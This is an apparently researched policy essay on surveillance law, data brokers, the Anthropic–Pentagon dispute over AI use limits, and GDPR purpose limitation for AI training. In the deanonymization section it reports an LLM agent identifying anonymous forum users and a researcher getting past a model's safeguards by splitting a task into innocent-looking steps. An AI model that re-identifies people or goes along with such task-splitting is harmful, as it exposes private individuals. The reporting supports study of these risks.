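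The government argued that two hours reveal little about a person and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, rejected both arguments. She reasoned that a single trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that people do not really share their movements with Google when they use ordinary features of a phone, especially since Google repeatedly prompted them to turn this one on. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but wanted to base the ruling on Chatrie's rights in his own papers and effects. Justice Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent, arguing among other things that the period was too short and that Google's records belonged under the third-party doctrine.

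Kagan's opinion also bears on the dispute over whether holding data is itself a harm. She reasoned that a narrow time window does little to protect people when officials can choose it from a complete record, because the threat to privacy comes from the government's access to all of a user's movements. This is closer to Nissenbaum's argument about power than to PCAST's view that harm begins with a specific use. But the ruling concerns the moment when the police obtain data from Google. It does not cover what they may do with lawfully obtained data a year later, a question the trial court in *Hasbajrami* answered for FBI queries.

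The justices left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful. The warrant let the officers decide whose movements to examine and whose names to request, without going back to a magistrate. They initially asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The data on three of the nine they chose showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital. Like the European approach, Jackson's requires a separate justification for each closer look at a person.

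### Google removes the store

The data store at issue had largely gone by the time the Supreme Court ruled. In July 2025 Google began keeping Location History on users' devices instead of its servers, and it told the court it could no longer answer geofence warrants for this data. Google had received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber had also received them, but Google was the only company known to respond.

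The change works as an acquisition rule that Google imposed on itself. Users can still look up where they had dinner two weeks ago, and the police can still seek a warrant for a particular suspect's phone. But the police can no longer ask one company who was near a crime. This matters most when they have no suspect, as in the Virginia robbery, where witnesses and camera footage had led nowhere.

Unlike a use rule, the new design does not depend on officers applying a legal test correctly or on an auditor checking their searches. It also took effect almost a year before the Supreme Court's decision, which came seven years after the robbery. But no court ordered the design, so Google could presumably reverse it. It also does not affect location data that phone companies and other apps collect.

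### Krent and Simmons on use restrictions

Harold Krent, an American law professor, argued in *Of Diaries and Data Banks* (1995) that whether a seizure is constitutionally reasonable depends partly on what the government does with the property or information afterwards. If the police take something for one purpose, the justification for taking it should also limit its later uses. On this view, a court that approves a blood test to identify a suspect has not also approved a study of his genes.

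The Supreme Court came close to this reasoning in *Maryland v. King* (2013). It allowed the police to take DNA from people arrested for serious crimes, partly because state law restricted the use of the samples to identification. The majority noted that testing them for predisposition to disease would raise further privacy concerns.

Ric Simmons, another law professor, took the opposite position in *The Mirage of Use Restrictions* (2017). The text of the Fourth Amendment does not mention use, and courts have generally let the police reuse evidence they obtained lawfully. Simmons thinks judges should deal with the dangers of new technology by regulating how the government gets information. The later cases *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* roughly follow that approach.

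Simmons has a good point about enforcement. Obtaining data from a company usually leaves a warrant or order that a defendant can challenge, while a later search inside a police system may leave no trace, as with the FBI's filter. A promise of careful use can also make judges too willing to approve a large collection, which is the objection to *Big Brother Watch*. But his argument from the amendment's text is less persuasive. The amendment requires searches to be reasonable, and that is hard to judge without knowing what the government may do with the results.

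The case of Stavros Ganias, an accountant in Connecticut, tests both positions. In 2003 Army investigators with a warrant copied his computers to look for evidence about two of his clients. They kept the copies, including personal files the warrant did not cover, and in 2006 the government obtained a second warrant to search those files for evidence that he had evaded tax himself. A panel of appeals judges ruled in 2014 that the government had no right to keep the unrelated files for so long. The full court reinstated the evidence in 2016 because the agents had relied on the second warrant in good faith, but did not decide whether keeping the files was lawful.

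Krent could object to the second search as a new use, though the second warrant arguably supplied the fresh justification he wanted. Simmons could object that the government had copied more than it needed. A strict retention limit would have settled the matter without either theory. The result also points to a problem that better doctrine would not solve, which is that the police have little to lose from a violation if courts admit the evidence anyway. The trial courts in both *Hasbajrami* and *Chatrie* found a constitutional violation but admitted the evidence on grounds of good faith.

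Simmons's preference for controlling acquisition seems right for Location History, since Google could provide the service without a central store. It works less well for the accident witness in Hesse, because the police have a good reason to write down her name and phone number, and a rule against collecting them would make accidents harder to investigate. If she needs protection from a program that links her to a burglary, that protection has to come from a rule on what the police may do with her details later, including whether they may copy them into the program.

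## Should a government be free to analyse with AI whatever it may lawfully buy?

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the police obtained location records by ordering a company to hand them over. US agencies can also buy such records from data brokers, without a warrant or other court order. Officials use the term "commercially available information" for data about people that anyone can buy. Since few rules limit what agencies may buy, most of the protection has to come from rules on what they do with it. In 2026 the Pentagon and two AI companies disagreed over whether an AI supplier may write such a rule.

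### From a phone to an agency

Suppose a nurse in Baltimore installs a free weather app. The app may contain another company's component, which sends that company her phone's location throughout the day. Each time the app has advertising space to fill, an automated auction sends details of her phone to many possible bidders, and those who lose can keep the details. Other companies track the websites she visits, and her supermarket's loyalty card records what she buys. Brokers combine all this with public records, and some also sell credit histories, incomes and insurance claims. She has no dealings with these brokers and probably couldn't name any of them.

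The Fourth Amendment mostly restrains officials who compel someone to hand over data, but a data broker sells it willingly. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy data. Neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* involved purchased data, so the Supreme Court has yet to decide whether such purchases require a warrant.

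Privacy statutes have a similar gap. Federal law generally bars phone and internet companies from volunteering customer records to the government, but allows them to give the same records to other companies, which may resell them. EPIC, a privacy group, argued in a joint submission to the White House budget office that agencies buy data to get round both the Fourth Amendment and these statutes.

The intelligence agencies' own guidelines made buying data even easier. Under them, anything the public can buy counted as publicly available, like a newspaper or a phone book, and officers were to prefer the least intrusive method of collection. Buying a person's location history therefore ranked among the least intrusive ways to get it.

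### What the government's advisers conceded

In January 2022 a panel of senior advisers to the Director of National Intelligence criticised this classification in a report published the following year. They wrote that the data on sale now covers nearly everyone, and that agencies could once have obtained such sensitive facts only by targeting a particular person for a stated reason. An agency could use the data to identify everyone who attended a protest, and a corrupt official could use it for blackmail or stalking. The advisers added that no government could have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones had much the same effect.

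They found that the agencies did not know what they had bought. Earlier attempts to find out, mostly from procurement records, had failed.

The panel did not recommend a ban. Foreign intelligence services can buy the same data, and the agencies told the panel they would be at a serious disadvantage without it. Some uses are also hard to object to. The Department of Homeland Security checks commercial databases to make sure it is investigating the right person, and agencies study how crowds move after a natural disaster.

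The DIA had a strict use rule for the location data it received from phones around the world. It moved the American records into a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from the agency's lawyers, its compliance office and its senior leaders. Staff received permission five times in two and a half years, whereas the FBI runs thousands of searches about Americans each year under Section 702. But the DIA still held the American records, and it could presumably relax the conditions because it had set them itself.

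ODNI's *Statement on the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) announced that every intelligence agency had accepted the panel's recommendations. The agencies would catalogue their purchases and follow extra requirements for the most sensitive data. The statement also acknowledged that AI tools can raise significant privacy concerns by combining records that seem harmless on their own. According to Sherman's *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (2026), ODNI published its first public report on these purchases in September 2026. Sherman wants Congress to require the same openness from federal law enforcement.

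### Naming people from scattered traces

A broker's location file usually contains no names, but it is rarely anonymous. In 2019 the *New York Times* obtained a file of more than 50 billion location points from over 12 million phones in the United States. Its reporters began identifying people within minutes, and they followed President Trump's movements through a Secret Service agent's phone. The nurse would be easy to find in such a file, because few other phones are at her address overnight and at her hospital during the working day.

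People who posted anonymously used to be better protected, because identifying them from their posts was only sometimes possible and took an investigator hours. Hardly anyone did it without a strong reason. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this work.

The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they knew each user's identity. A model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers had names, account handles and personal web addresses removed from the summary. They then gave it to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. In the rest, it mostly declined to guess. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so an agency could try 100,000 accounts for $100,000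 to $400,000.

The agent did less well on two smaller groups of Reddit users, finding 25% to 52% of them. The researchers also tried it on interviews with scientists that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to correctly identify nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, though the researchers could not fully verify the matches. Another researcher had earlier identified six of 24 scientists from the same set of interviews by splitting the task into innocent-looking steps to get past the model's safeguards.

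A second experiment helps explain why better models can get more out of the same data. The researchers tried to match Hacker News accounts to a large pool of LinkedIn profiles, and set the system to guess only when it was sure enough to be right 99% of the time. An older statistical method found 0.1% of the matches. Searching for similar profiles with the help of a language model found 4.4%. When a model also reasoned about the best candidates from that search, the figure rose to 45.1%, although the people had revealed nothing more about themselves.

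These figures probably overstate the risk to a careful person. Someone who links to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide, and the matching experiment assumed that every account had a match in the pool. If many accounts had no match, more guesses would be wrong. Wrong guesses are also dangerous, because in a criminal investigation the 25 people the agent misidentified would have become suspects.

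The experiments used text from the web, not purchased records, but a government could combine the two. If the nurse complains anonymously on a forum about certain night shifts, a model could check which phones were at her hospital on those nights. An official who approves a purchase today cannot know what next year's model will find in it, as in PCAST's earlier point about the value of data. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that commercial language models now give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans.

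### Anthropic refuses and OpenAI signs

Anthropic had supplied models for the US government's classified networks since June 2024. It relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his staff to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept.

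In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused to supply AI for mass domestic surveillance. He wrote that where such surveillance is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. His example was that the government may buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He also considered current models too unreliable for use in fully autonomous weapons.

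The Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would keep Claude out of military systems. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to make the company remove its limits. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

Hegseth then announced that he would apply the label, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it would challenge the label in court, and that the government had never publicly applied it to an American company.

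OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It published parts of the contract the next day and announced an amendment on 2 March. The Pentagon made Anthropic's label official on 3 March and on 6 March ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### What OpenAI's clause allows

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces both the original wording and the amendment. The original let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes" and required it to follow existing surveillance law when handling private information. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information", as far as this was consistent with those laws.

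That would have done little to protect the nurse. Almost any internal procedure arguably makes monitoring constrained. Intelligence guidelines treat data on open sale as publicly available, so a lawyer could also argue that her purchased location history was not private information. And the clause relied on the same laws that allow the purchase.

The amendment is considerably better. It provides that OpenAI's models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. It adds that the Pentagon understands this to forbid "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, expressly including buying or using commercial data for that purpose. On a natural reading, this prohibits something the law permits, which is what Anthropic had asked for.

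The main criticism is that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" do not rule out incidental collection. An analyst might give the model a purchased file of phone movements around the port of Baltimore and ask which phones had been near a foreign ship's crew. To answer, the model has to examine thousands of phones, including the nurse's, and it may report that she met one of the sailors twice, even though nobody set out to monitor her. Section 702 draws a similar line between targeting Americans and collecting their messages incidentally. Lawyers who read the clause the same way would probably conclude that the port analysis was allowed.

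Other wording in the amendment is also uncertain. Its first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. The clause covers "personal or identifiable information", but whether a file without names is identifiable depends on how well the model can re-identify people. If the parties take the re-identification experiments into account when they interpret the phrase, it covers nearly any detailed file about people.

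According to OpenAI, the contract refers to surveillance law as it stands today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The published passages do not clearly support this. They cite a dated version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but cite the surveillance statutes only by the year Congress passed each one. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle this.

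The agreement also excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which would need a new contract. That is a real limit for now, but it also means the clause does not bind the agencies whose work most resembles surveillance. The contract does not restrict the FBI or the immigration authorities either, because they belong to other departments.

OpenAI has more means of checking compliance than most vendors. It runs the models on cloud servers, keeps control of its safety systems, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. It also uses classifiers, which are programs that flag prohibited requests. But a request to find patterns in a list of phone movements looks much the same whether the phones are in Odesa or Baltimore, and the classifier has no information about the analyst's intention. If OpenAI does find a breach, the remedy it mentions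 is to end the contract.

### Who should set the limit?

The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits on what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own. There is a good democratic argument for this, since voters can remove the politicians who write surveillance law but not the executives of an AI company. A supplier can also change its usage policy at any time, and a commander cannot easily plan around one that may decide halfway through an operation that a task breaks its terms.

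Amodei accepted part of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and that the Pentagon was free to choose another contractor. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supports the company on this point. He thinks a firm may decide what uses to sell its product for, and that a government that dislikes the terms may buy elsewhere but may not try to destroy the firm.

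That seems right as long as the government can buy from someone else. If one company had the only capable model, its terms would work almost like a law that no legislature had passed. In this case the Pentagon had an agreement with a competitor on the day of the deadline, so Anthropic's refusal hardly threatened democratic control of the military, but it also could not protect the public for long.

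Amodei's claim that the law lags behind the technology is also well supported, and much of the evidence comes from the government. Its own advisers found that agencies were applying rules made for phone books to data that can reveal a person's movements and associations. A practice can therefore be lawful just because nobody with the authority to forbid it has considered what AI makes possible. This weakens the Pentagon's argument, which depends on Congress having weighed the matter and chosen to allow it. But the gap in the law is a better reason to pass a new statute than to let a vendor set the rule.

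Wittes is less impressed by how Anthropic worded its ban on "mass surveillance". The phrase has no fixed meaning in American law, and some things that fit it are lawful and unobjectionable, such as filming everyone who walks up to the Pentagon and comparing their faces with pictures of known terrorists. He asks whether the ban covers only collecting data or also analysing it. If it covers analysis, it might stop the military from studying vaccination records or checking where American civilians live before bombing an area.

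He proposes defining surveillance as covert acquisition of bulk data on Americans without a warrant or similar legal process. He would extend the ban on surveillance beyond communications to other data, such as satellite imagery, and apply it whether or not the acquisition is legal. But he would let Claude analyse anything the government already has, because he thinks a vendor should not regulate the government's "internal handling of data it has lawfully acquired".

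Wittes's definition is clearer than Anthropic's wording, and an outsider could check it more easily. But it would remove most of the protection in the case that worried Amodei, where a procurement officer buys the nurse's records and the model only analyses them afterwards. Claude might have to refuse to help with the purchase, but it could then build a profile of the nurse from the file. The definition works only if somebody else controls what the government acquires, and almost nobody controls what data it buys. Germany's constitutional court, by contrast, treats that kind of analysis as a separate intrusion.

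His examples do show that a ban on analysis needs exceptions. A rule could forbid the model to single out or profile Americans in bulk data without legal process, but allow studies whose results are only about groups. The military could then map where civilians live or how a disease spreads. In the port analysis, the government would need legal process before the model reported on the nurse.

### The court rulings

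The courts have ruled on how the government treated Anthropic, but not yet on whether agencies may analyse purchased data with AI. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on the use of AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain risk designation, made under a 2018 law on procurement security. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, but it had not decided by 20 November.

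Under the September ruling, the government may treat a vendor's ability to build use limits into its model as a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Yet building a limit into the model is what makes it effective, since a vendor that can only write the limit into a contract has to trust the customer to obey it. OpenAI also claims full control over the safety systems around its models, so the same reasoning could in principle apply if it ever used that control to block the Pentagon's work.

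### A ban on buying

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would restrict acquisition instead. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies could not pay a third party for records about people in the United States, or Americans abroad, that come from their phones, online accounts or the companies that provide these services. Other agencies could not pass such records on to them, and courts could not admit the records as evidence. An agency that wanted the nurse's location history would need a warrant or another suitable court order. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it.

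| Rule | Who can check it | What happens if the Pentagon changes vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance | Anthropic, as far as it can see how customers use Claude | The ban no longer affects the work |
| OpenAI's ban on intentional domestic surveillance | OpenAI, through its classifiers and cleared staff | The ban no longer affects the work |
| The Act's ban on buying records | Auditors, Congress and courts, from contracts, payments and evidence at trial | The ban still applies |

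When the Pentagon removes Claude, it keeps all the data it has bought, and the next model can read that data under whatever terms the next company accepted. The Pentagon could also run a model with published weights on its own servers, where no vendor would see the requests. A vendor's rule therefore protects Americans only if every capable vendor insists on something similar. A statute could restrict how the agencies themselves use the data, and that restriction would survive a change of vendor, but someone would still have to inspect what analysts asked the models to do.

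A purchase is easier to check because it leaves a contract and a payment. But the 2022 panel found that the agencies could not list their own purchases from procurement records. The DIA's location data would have been easy to miss because the DIA funded another agency to buy it. The Act's ban on passing records between agencies addresses this, although an auditor would still have to trace the transfer.

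Restrictions on sellers also need enforcement. Maryland, where the nurse lives, prohibits companies from selling sensitive data, including precise location. *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports allegations that brokers are breaking the state's privacy law by selling data to police and federal immigration agencies.

The Act would do less about data that agencies already hold, and nothing about posts that anyone can read for free. The agent that identified the Hacker News users worked entirely from public web pages. Such material could still be covered by a rule on use or a duty to delete. H.R. 5167, an intelligence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require agencies to delete public or purchased information about Americans that was collected incidentally, and would require audits of what agencies spend on such data. The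 deletion requirement would cover the gap left by the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's clause. But an agency would first have to work out which records are about Americans, and if the records have no names, it may have to identify the people in them.

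## How is purpose limitation enforced when data is reused for AI?

American agencies can analyse purchased location data partly because no general federal law ties data to the purpose for which a company collected it. The EU adopted such a law in 1995 and replaced it with the GDPR in 2018. The GDPR's purpose limitation rule, Article 5(1)(b), requires organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes and bans processing that is incompatible with them. Processing covers almost anything an organisation can do with data, including copying it into a training set. Research, statistics and archiving in the public interest count as compatible if the organisation applies suitable safeguards.

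### The compatibility test

A company that wants to reuse personal data for a new purpose can ask people for consent, rely on a law that permits the new use for an important public objective, or show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for judging compatibility. The company applies them itself but must be able to justify the result to a regulator. US agencies similarly decide for themselves what counts as a "routine use".

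Suppose an online mattress shop has kept 400,000 customer support chats. In one, a woman asks for a firmer mattress because she has a slipped disc, and says which week she will be in hospital. The shop is considering training a small model on the chats to draft replies for its own staff, or selling them to a company that develops general-purpose language models.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | Drafting the shop's own replies | Selling the chats to a developer |
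|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since both help customers with their orders | Weak |
| Context, including people's relationship with the company | Customers might expect a shop to learn from old complaints | Few would expect a company they have never dealt with to get their messages |
| Nature of the data | Mostly delivery dates, with some remarks about health | The same |
| Possible consequences | A draft might reveal one customer's details to another | The same could happen in a product with millions of users, and the shop could not correct it |
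| Safeguards | The shop can remove names and restrict access | The shop can remove names, but then has to trust the buyer |

The GDPR does not assign weights to the factors. According to Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, the test becomes stricter as the consequences for people become more serious. The first project would probably pass. The second would probably fail, and if it did, the shop would need its customers' consent.

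The remark about the slipped disc is a problem for both projects because it is health data, a special category that companies may process only under narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent. The shop should therefore have a person or a program find and remove such remarks before training.

The result depends much more on the purpose than on the technology. If the shop used the same chats to train a model to identify customers who often complain, so that it could stop offering them discounts, the new purpose would be only weakly related to customer support, and the people who had asked for help would bear the consequences.

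### Digi and Schrems

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained the test in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). Digi is a large Hungarian internet and television provider. After a server failed in April 2018, it copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to find and correct the errors, but forgot to delete the copy afterwards. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" accessed data the company held on about 322,000 people and told Digi, which deleted the test database and reported the breach to the Hungarian regulator.

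The court asked for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the two purposes, and for the new use to respect customers' legitimate expectations. It indicated that the copying met this standard, because errors in the customer database could disrupt the service that people had paid for. But keeping the copy after the tests ended broke the separate rule on storage. Digi said this was an oversight, but the court considered that irrelevant.

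Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, a law firm's note on the case, suggests that meeting one of the criteria may be enough to pass the test. That is hard to reconcile with the judgment, which requires taking all five into account.

Under *Digi*, the mattress shop could probably copy its chats for training, but it would have to delete the copy once it no longer needed it for the model. Developers may want to keep training data so they can retrain the model or find out why it gave a bad answer, so the shop would need to decide in advance when the work is finished.

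Two years later, the court ruled on a case that Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had brought against Meta over its use of data collected outside Facebook, including sensitive data, for advertising. It held in October 2024 that data minimisation prevents a social network from using all the personal data it has obtained for targeted advertising without any limit on time or distinction between types of data (National Law Review, *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data*, 2024).

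A company that trains a model on everything it has ever stored also does not distinguish data by age or type, so the reasoning seems to apply there too. However, the case was about advertisements aimed at particular people. A developer could reply that training uses each person's data only to adjust a model that serves everyone.

### A purpose for a model that can do almost anything

Unlike the shop, the developer of a general-purpose model does not know what its model will be used for, because customers will find uses that nobody has thought of yet. The developer cannot comply if a "specified" purpose means listing those uses before it collects the data. But if "training AI" is specific enough, the rule restricts almost nothing.

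CNIL, the French regulator, has tried to find a middle way. In its guidance, it accepts a purpose for general-purpose development if the developer names the type of system and lists the capabilities it can reasonably foresee. CNIL considers "development of a generative AI model" too vague, but accepts descriptions such as a large language model that can answer questions, write emails and code, translate, summarise, classify text and analyse feelings, or a voice recognition model that can identify a speaker and the speaker's language, age and gender.

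A regulator can check the model's capabilities against the list, but the harm usually depends on the use. A bank could use the voice model to confirm that a caller is the account holder, and a police force could use it to pick one person out of thousands of recorded calls. Both would be using a capability on the list. For a language model, the list is so long that few later uses would fall outside it.

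CNIL partly makes up for this by telling developers to remind their customers that each deployment needs its own purpose. It also recommends, without requiring it, that developers name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, the functions excluded by design and, where possible, the conditions of use. For example, the developer of an image classifier can leave emotions out of the categories it recognises. Such a limit is much easier to test than a promise about use.

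### Meta's training on public posts

In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. The Irish Data Protection Commission, its main regulator in the EU, had requested the pause. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start the training on 27 May and provide a form for people who wanted to object. A German consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training.

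The court refused on 23 May. It relied mainly on "legitimate interest", a legal ground in the GDPR that lets a company process data without consent if it needs the data for an interest that people's rights do not outweigh. The judges provisionally thought Meta had such an interest and no less intrusive way to pursue it that would be equally effective. They gave weight to the facts that the posts were already public, that Meta had informed its users, and that they could object or make their posts private.

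The ruling decided only the urgent application, and it leaves a problem with old posts unresolved. The compatibility test concerns what people expected when they posted. Someone who shared pictures of a birthday party with friends, and perhaps strangers, in 2012 could hardly have expected them to be used to train a language model. A notice sent in 2025 changes only what she can expect from then on.

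The right to object helps her if she reads the notice in time. After training, an objection can keep her posts out of the next model, but it will not reliably remove what the current one has learned. The right does little for her less careful friends, and a guest at the party who never had an account may not have heard about the training.

### How often do regulators enforce the rule?

Nobody appears to have published a count of GDPR decisions that rest on purpose limitation. The best-known public list of fines, maintained by the law firm CMS, groups breaches of purpose limitation with breaches of the other general principles, such as fairness and minimisation. Without a count, nobody can say what a typical fine is or how long a typical case takes.

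Individual cases give only a rough idea of how purpose limitation is enforced. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000), or roughly 77 cents for each person whose data a hacker reached. In 2022 the Italian regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search service from photographs on the web, €20 million. Clearview had broken several principles, including purpose limitation.

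In Digi's case, about two years passed between the copying and the fine, and another two and a half before the EU court ruled. The regulator might never have learned of the test database if the hacker had kept quiet. Reuse for training would be at least as hard to notice from outside, because the data need not leave the company and, as with memorised text, the finished model may not clearly show what data it was trained on.

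### Broken promises in the United States

The FTC has no general rule on purpose limitation to enforce. It relies on a law against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can usually act when a company breaks its own promise about data. In February 2024 it warned that a company might break this law by quietly rewriting its terms to let it train AI on existing customers' data. It took a similar view in 2023, when the genetic testing company 1Health.io agreed to pay $75,000 in a case partly about a retroactive change to its privacy policy.

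Two later cases concern data that companies passed on against their promises. In 2024 Avast, which sold software that was supposed to protect people from online tracking, agreed to pay $16.5 million for selling its users' browsing records through a subsidiary. In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its owner, Match. It alleged that in 2014 OkCupid had given another company nearly three million users' photographs, along with location and other data, although its privacy policy did not allow this. The recipient was Clarifai, which develops image recognition. The settlement came about twelve years after the transfer and includes no fine, but it forbids the companies to misrepresent what they do with data.

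These cases resemble purpose limitation, since a company told people one thing and did another. But an American company largely chooses how much to promise. If the mattress shop's first privacy policy had clearly said that it might sell support chats for AI training, the FTC could not have accused it of breaking a promise. A European regulator could still ask whether that purpose was specific and legitimate and whether the shop needed all the data.

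### Purpose limitation for models

The GDPR has a further gap after training. If a model's weights contain no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to them, and the owner can sell the model for any purpose. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes to close this gap by attaching a purpose to the model itself.

Their example is a university hospital whose psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings for research. The researchers use the recordings to train a model that predicts depression or anxiety from speech, and they make sure that neither the data nor the model identifies anyone. They then sell the model to an insurance company, which runs it on calls to its hotline. The sale involves no personal data, so the GDPR does not restrict it. The GDPR does apply when the insurer analyses an applicant's voice, but the applicant will usually consent, because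 refusing means not getting insurance. The insurer could also build the model into a larger scoring program, which might never store or display a diagnosis.

The model can harm anyone who phones the insurer, including people who have never seen a psychiatrist, so the patients are not its main victims. Data protection law also gives the patients no say over it. Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's first definition of purpose limitation, a company could train, use and transfer a model only "for the purposes for which the training data was collected". Their second definition would require anyone who trains on a data set to prove why it was originally collected and keep to that purpose. This would cover an insurer that obtains the anonymised recordings and trains its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also want developers to register models that lend themselves to high-risk reuse with a supervisory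 authority.

The proposal fits the hospital case well. The data has one clear source and one clear purpose, a contract records the sale, and an inspector could ask the insurer where each part of its scoring program came from. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the proposal would even help research, because patients could volunteer their recordings without worrying about who might buy the results. But much would depend on how broadly the hospital wrote the purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example of a purpose is "medical care", and an insurer that offers its customers a mental health programme might claim to be providing medical care.

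If the hospital published the weights instead of selling them, the insurer could download the model without signing anything. A licence could forbid the insurer's use, but the hospital couldn't see what the insurer did with the model on its own computers. A regulator could still enforce the rule against the insurer by inspecting it. The rule would also apply to the hospital if publication counted as a transfer for any purpose, but this would effectively ban publishing the weights of any model trained on purpose-bound data. Such a ban may be right for a model that guesses at psychiatric illness from a voice, but withholding the weights of a model that finds tumours in X-rays would be a serious loss.

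The rule fits general-purpose models less well. Their training data comes from millions of people who wrote for different purposes, such as selling a bicycle or mourning a parent. A strict reading would allow only purposes common to all the data, and there are probably none. A loose reading, in which everyone who posts in public has the purpose of "informing the public", would allow nearly everything. The rule would also be stricter than the GDPR, because its definition has no equivalent of the compatibility test, which allows closely related uses.

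A narrower version seems workable. It would cover models trained on data that people gave an institution for a particular reason, such as medical, school or police records, and would still apply after someone sells the model or builds it into another system. For general models, a law that forbids particular uses, such as insurers inferring illness from a voice, would protect callers regardless of the model's training data.

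### The Digital Omnibus

While these scholars want to extend purpose limitation, EU governments are considering whether to make reuse for AI easier. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws that it expects to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). One new article would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when developing or running AI.

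In April 2026, a draft from the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, explicitly opposed this article, according to the headline of Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the position the member states agreed on 21 October includes a version of it, Article 88bis. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the three institutions negotiate a final text. According to *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, so the article may well change again.

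Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that developers often rely on legitimate interest already, but whether they may do so is disputed. Article 88bis would settle the dispute in their favour but still require them to weigh their interest against people's rights. Sensitive data, such as health data, could be in a training set only as an incidental residue. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

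The main argument for the change is legal certainty. *Digital Regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, welcomes the change for that reason. A developer that cannot tell whether its training is lawful may go elsewhere or leave out Europeans' data, which could make its models worse at European languages. The Cologne judges had to reach an answer within weeks, and a court in another country might have decided differently.

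noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the campaign group that Schrems founded, describes the change as "digital expropriation". The group argues that processing for AI would become lawful automatically, even for people who were never customers and for messages they typed decades ago. It also thinks that the large American companies would gain most, since few European firms have as much data or money.

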